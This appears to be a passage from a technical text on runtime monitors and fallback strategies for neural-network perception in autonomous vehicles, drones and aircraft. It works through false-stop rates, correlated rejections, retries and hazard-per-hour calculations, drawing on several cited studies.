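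The system could also switch to a simpler controller that doesn't use the network. Ferreira and colleagues point out that such controllers are hard to design for systems that depend on vision, so most systems hand control to a person or brake hard. A handover is dangerous when the situation needs a fast reaction, and hard braking may be dangerous on a motorway.

Even stopping or landing is safe only in the right place. In *Closing the Loop on Runtime Monitors with Fallback-Safe MPC*, a drone that loses its vision has to land, but it must not land on a road. At every step, the controller plans both its normal route and an escape route to safe ground, and takes only actions that keep the escape route open. Before crossing a road, the simulated drone slows down until it finds an escape route on the far side. With a controller that looked for an escape route only after the vision failed, the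 drone landed on the road. The drawback of always keeping an escape route open is that the drone flies more cautiously even when the monitor never raises an alarm.

How many false alarms are acceptable depends on how much disruption each one causes. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (2021) contrasts a system that stops aircraft from flying into the ground with lift doors. Pilots trusted the aircraft system only because it rarely intervened needlessly, while a false alarm in lift doors matters little because people can take the stairs.

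Ahmedt-Aristizabal, Khamis and colleagues (2026), in *RESCUE*, calculated this limit for simulated robot arms that neural networks control. If a share p of attempts fail, stopping and restarting after an alarm pays only if the share of successful attempts it interrupts is below

p/(1 − p) × (average saving per failed attempt) / (cost of a false alarm)

Suppose 10% of attempts fail, an alarm on each of them saves half the time a restart takes, and a false alarm wastes as much time as two restarts. The monitor then saves time overall only if it interrupts fewer than 2.8% of successful attempts. In the experiments, this limit was only 2.0% to 3.3%, even for an ideal detector that recognised every failure immediately. Failures there only wasted time, and the limit would be much higher if a failure could injure someone.

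### Stopping after several rejections in a row

A system that stopped at every rejection would be unusable. At 36,000 frames an hour and a false-rejection rate of 2% per frame, it would make about 700 false stops an hour. Suppose it stops only after three rejections in a row. If rejections are independent, the probability that three given frames are all falsely rejected is 0.02³, or 8 in a million. This gives about one false stop every three and a half hours.

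Real rejections are not independent, because consecutive frames look alike. Whatever put one frame close to a decision boundary, or loosened its bound, is usually still there a tenth of a second later. Buerkle, Oboril and colleagues (2022), in *Safe Perception*, tested a monitor that uses a laser scanner to find objects that a car's main perception system has missed. Its false alarms came from overhanging branches, roadside plants and spray behind another car, all of which can stay in view for many frames.

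Changes in weather and light last even longer. In the taxiing simulation in *Closing the Loop on Runtime Monitors with Fallback-Safe MPC*, rain begins after 20 seconds, the network's estimates immediately get worse, and the aircraft leaves the runway in all 20 runs. Neighbouring frames also seem to add little information. With the threshold set to catch 95% of errors, the object-detector monitor in *TRIM* (2026) raised false alarms on 83% of inputs when it used one frame and 77% when it used eight.

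A simple model shows the effect on the number of stops. Let q be the share of frames that the monitor falsely rejects, and c the probability that it rejects a frame after falsely rejecting the previous one. If the system stops after k rejections in a row, then

false stops per hour = 36,000 × q × (1 − c) × cᵏ⁻¹

The table uses q = 2% and k = 3.

| c | Average length of a run of rejections | False stops per hour |
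|---|---|---|
| 0.02 (independent) | 1 frame | 0.28 |
| 0.2 | 1.25 frames | 23 |
| 0.5 | 2 frames | 90 |
| 0.9 | 10 frames | 58 |
| 0.99 | 100 frames | 7 |

At c = 0.5, the system stops about 320 times as often as the independent calculation predicts, although the monitor rejects the same share of frames. When c rises above about 0.67, stops become less frequent because the rejections merge into fewer, longer runs.

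If a single alarm triggers the fallback, clustering has the opposite effect. With c = 0.9, false stops fall from about 700 to 72 an hour. *Advanced Receiver Autonomous Integrity Monitoring* (2024) reports a similar effect in satellite navigation, where noise persisted over time and the probability of a false alert per sample was therefore less than a sixth of what it would be with independent noise.

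Waiting for more rejections before stopping reduces false stops but can cause a long delay. With c = 0.9, the system would have to wait for 54 rejections in a row to get back to 0.28 false stops an hour. That takes 5.4 seconds, in which a car at 50 km/h travels 75 metres. A retry is more useful if it changes the check or the input. If a loose bound caused the rejection, a slower and tighter check of the same frame may succeed. If the input really is close to a boundary, the system needs a different view, for example from another camera.

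Engineers therefore have to measure false stops on continuous recordings, not on shuffled test images. *Collision Risk Estimation via Loss Prediction in End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2025) counts each run of false alarms as one event and reports events per minute of driving. It notes that its 50 minutes of validation data are far too short to measure a rate as low as one false alarm an hour.

### More readings, more chances to be wrong

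Every new reading is another opportunity for the monitor to accept a wrong answer. Let w be the probability that a reading produces an accepted wrong answer, and r the probability of a rejection. If the system takes up to k independent readings and acts on the first accepted answer, the probability that it acts on a wrong one is

w × (1 + r + r² + … + rᵏ⁻¹)

For the pessimistic monitor in the previous section's example, w was at most 0.0009 and r was 0.28. Three readings raise the probability only slightly, from 0.0009 to 0.0012. The increase is much larger in a difficult scene. Suppose the monitor rejects 90% of the frames that show a half-hidden pedestrian, accepts a correct answer on 6% and accepts a wrong one on 4%.

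| Readings allowed | Probability of acting on a wrong answer |
|---|---|
| 1 | 4% |
| 3 | 11% |
| 10 | 26% |
| no limit | 40% |

Retrying thus weakens the protection most in the scenes where the monitor is most needed. An attacker who can alter every frame also gets another attempt with each reading. With randomized smoothing, the risk grows even if the frame doesn't change, because the probability of at least one error in ten checks at α = 0.001 can be up to 1%.

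### An aircraft that taxis by camera

In their taxiing study, Păsăreanu and colleagues follow errors and rejections through a whole control loop. A controller steers left, right or straight ahead based on the network's estimates of the aircraft's heading and distance from the centre line. The aircraft must stay within 8 metres of the centre line and turn no more than 35 degrees away from it.

Păsăreanu and colleagues replace the camera and the 24-layer network with a table of probabilities, because neither can be analysed exactly in this loop. They divide the distance into five classes and the heading into three, then count how often the network confuses them on labelled images. For instance, when the aircraft points straight ahead, the network classifies 67.5% of images correctly, 30.4% as a left turn and 2.1% as a right turn. These frequencies go into the Markov chain, along with the controller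 and a simple model of the aircraft's movement. The chain gives the probability of each kind of failure within a given number of steps.

The runtime check consists of rules extracted from the network. A decision tree finds patterns of neuron values that occur when an estimate is wrong by more than 1 metre or 5 degrees. One rule covered 755 of 5,554 images, and the network was wrong on all 755. If a live image matches a rule, the system takes another reading, and after ten failed checks in a row it aborts. A fast local robustness check could replace these rules.

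Among accepted images, the error rate was 24% for the heading, down from 30%, and 34.2% for the distance, down from 37.6%. Păsăreanu and colleagues plot the resulting failure probabilities without listing them, but they also publish the full model. For 30 steps, it gives approximately these values:

| | Without the check | With the check |
|---|---|---|
| Leaves the taxiway | 0.21 | 0.14 |
| Turns too far | 0.25 | 0.13 |
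| Aborts | – | about 0.000001 |

A modest improvement in accuracy therefore prevented about a third of the departures from the taxiway and nearly half of the excessive turns. One reason is that a failure usually takes several wrong estimates, so small gains in the accuracy of each estimate combine to prevent more failures. The probabilities of failure are still far too high for a real aircraft.

The abort probability is much less reliable than the other two, because the model treats the ten readings as independent. A single reading fails with probability 0.179, so all ten fail with probability 0.179¹⁰, or about 3 in 100 million per step. If each failed reading were followed by another with probability 0.9, the figure would be 0.179 × 0.9⁹, or about 7% per step. The small value therefore mostly reflects the assumption of independence, although Păsăreanu and colleagues present it as a sign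 that the fail-safe mechanism works well.

The model also uses the same acceptance rate, 82.1%, in every state. In the data, the check accepted 95% of images when the aircraft was turned left but only 79% when it pointed straight ahead. According to the paper, a separate rate for each state would be more precise.

Errors can also cluster by operating condition, which a single table for all conditions hides. *Scenario-based Compositional Verification of Autonomous Systems with Neural Perception* reports that the same network estimates the heading correctly on 91% of bright images but only 54% of dark ones. An aircraft taxiing at night is therefore subject to the lower accuracy on every frame. The paper models each condition separately, links the models in sequence, and derives a bound on the failure probability that holds for any order of conditions.

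### When the network improves but the system doesn't

Engineers often retrain a network after they have tested its monitor. Terrosi, Strigini and Bondavalli (2022), in *Impact of Machine Learning on Safety Monitors*, asked whether the monitor remains as useful after retraining. They trained a network to drive a car in the CARLA simulator and saved five versions during training. The monitor, which stayed the same for all five, used a laser scanner and a conventional program to detect obstacles and trigger the emergency brake.

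They tested each version in 2,400 scenarios, which combined 150 routes, four levels of traffic and four random seeds. The car first drove without the monitor until it crashed or arrived. They then replayed the same drive and let the monitor brake only in the last two seconds before a crash. This method shows which crashes the monitor can prevent, but a false alarm could never cause a crash in these tests.

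More training reduced crashes overall, but the monitor prevented a smaller share of those that remained. The largest reversal came with twice the usual number of vehicles:

| Version of the network | Crashes per km, network alone | Crashes prevented by the monitor | Crashes per km with the monitor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Second | 0.69 | 75% | 0.17 |
| Fifth | 0.51 | 60% | 0.20 |

The fifth version crashed 26% less often on its own but 18% more often with the monitor, because it had learned to avoid many of the situations that the monitor handled well. An engineer who used the fifth version's crash rate on its own, and the share of crashes the monitor prevented for the second version, to estimate the fifth version's crash rate with the monitor would have underestimated it by 39%, averaged over the four levels of traffic.

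These cars crashed far more often than any real product would, and Terrosi and colleagues present the result as proof that the effect can happen, not as an estimate of how common it is. The same effect could plausibly occur with robustness monitors. Training for larger radii may remove the unstable errors that the monitor would have rejected and leave mostly stable errors, which it accepts. Engineers therefore need to test the network and the monitor together after every retraining.

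### From misclassifications to hazards per hour

Safety standards usually limit hazards per hour of operation, while tests of a network measure errors per input. The two are connected by how often a dangerous situation arises:

hazards per hour = dangerous situations per hour × probability that the system handles one wrongly

*Probabilistic Risk Assessment of an Obstacle Detection System* (Gleirscher, Haxthausen and Peleska, 2023) applies this to driverless freight trains, with a limit of 10⁻⁷ missed obstacles per hour. The detector has three modules, each with two channels that examine camera images, one using a neural network and the other using conventional image processing. The train misses an obstacle only if all six channels miss it. The paper assumes that each channel misses an obstacle with probability 0.04, and that an obstacle or a badly degraded image appears twice a day.

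| Part of the detector | Probability of a miss | Hazards per hour |
|---|---|---|
| One channel | 0.04 | 3.3 × 10⁻³ |
| One module | 0.04² = 0.0016 | 1.3 × 10⁻⁴ |
| All three modules | 0.0016³ ≈ 4.1 × 10⁻⁹ | 3.4 × 10⁻¹⁰ |

The paper gives 6 × 10⁻⁵ for one module, which doesn't match its own formula, but its final figure is correct. The complete detector seems to beat the limit by a factor of about 300.

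This result depends almost entirely on the modules' misses being independent. If one in 1,300 of a module's misses came from a cause that also made the other two modules miss, that cause alone would use up the limit. Gleirscher and colleagues propose testing whether the two channels of a module rely on different pixels, and they expect the sensors themselves to detect fog or a sandstorm. But two channels can rely on different parts of an unusual obstacle and both fail to recognise it.

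The design can also reduce the train's availability, because a false alarm from any of the six channels can stop the train. A module reports an obstacle if either of its channels does, and the train brakes as soon as the modules disagree. The paper does not estimate how often false alarms would stop the train.

The same conversion works for a network with a robustness monitor, as long as engineers count encounters rather than frames. A car may record 50 frames as it passes a pedestrian, and the errors in those frames are closely related. Engineers need the probability that the system acts on a wrong answer long enough to cause harm during the encounter, including all retries.

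### Choosing the tolerance and the stop rule

Suppose engineers are designing a shuttle bus that meets 20 pedestrians an hour. The limit is one dangerous miss in 10,000 hours, and a radar catches all but one in 100 of the camera system's misses. The camera system may then miss a pedestrian with probability 10⁻⁴ / (20 × 0.01) = 0.0005 per encounter, provided that fog or rain doesn't disable the camera and the radar together. The availability target allows false alarms to keep the bus standing for 1% of the time, or 36 seconds an hour, and each false stop lasts 30 seconds.

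The engineers must choose a tolerance ε of at least 0.08 to cover the sensor noise they have measured. They must also set the stop rule so that the bus stops before it has driven too far without a fresh answer. If one second without an answer is safe at the planned speed, the bus has to stop after at most 10 rejections in a row.

The engineers then replay recorded drives with several combinations. The miss probabilities and rejection rates in the table are invented, and the number of stops is calculated from the formula above with c = 0.5.

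| ε | Rejections before a stop | Frames falsely rejected | False stops per hour | Standstill per hour | Missed pedestrians per encounter |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 10 | 0.5% | 0.18 | 5 s | 0.0008 |
| 0.1 | 5 | 2% | 22.5 | 675 s | 0.00035 |
| 0.1 | 10 | 2% | 0.70 | 21 s | 0.0004 |
| 0.2 | 10 | 8% | 2.8 | 84 s | 0.0003 |

Only ε = 0.1 with a stop after 10 rejections meets both targets. The smallest tolerance doesn't cover the sensor noise and leads to too many missed pedestrians, while the largest stops the bus too often. Rejections that the exact monitor would also make will cause further stops, so the engineers should leave some margin in the availability target. If a sudden stop can cause an accident, they also have to count that risk towards the hazard limit.

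The recordings must be long enough to support the choice. Fourteen false stops in 20 hours would give an estimate of 0.70 an hour, with a 95% upper limit of about 1.1, just below the target's maximum of 1.2. Showing that the miss probability is below 0.0005 requires at least 6,000 encounters without a miss, which amounts to 300 hours of driving.

If no combination works, driving more slowly is a good first step, because the bus can then safely wait for more rejections before it stops. A tighter bound or a network trained for certification would reduce the number of rejections, but the engineers would have to measure every figure in the table again after retraining the network.
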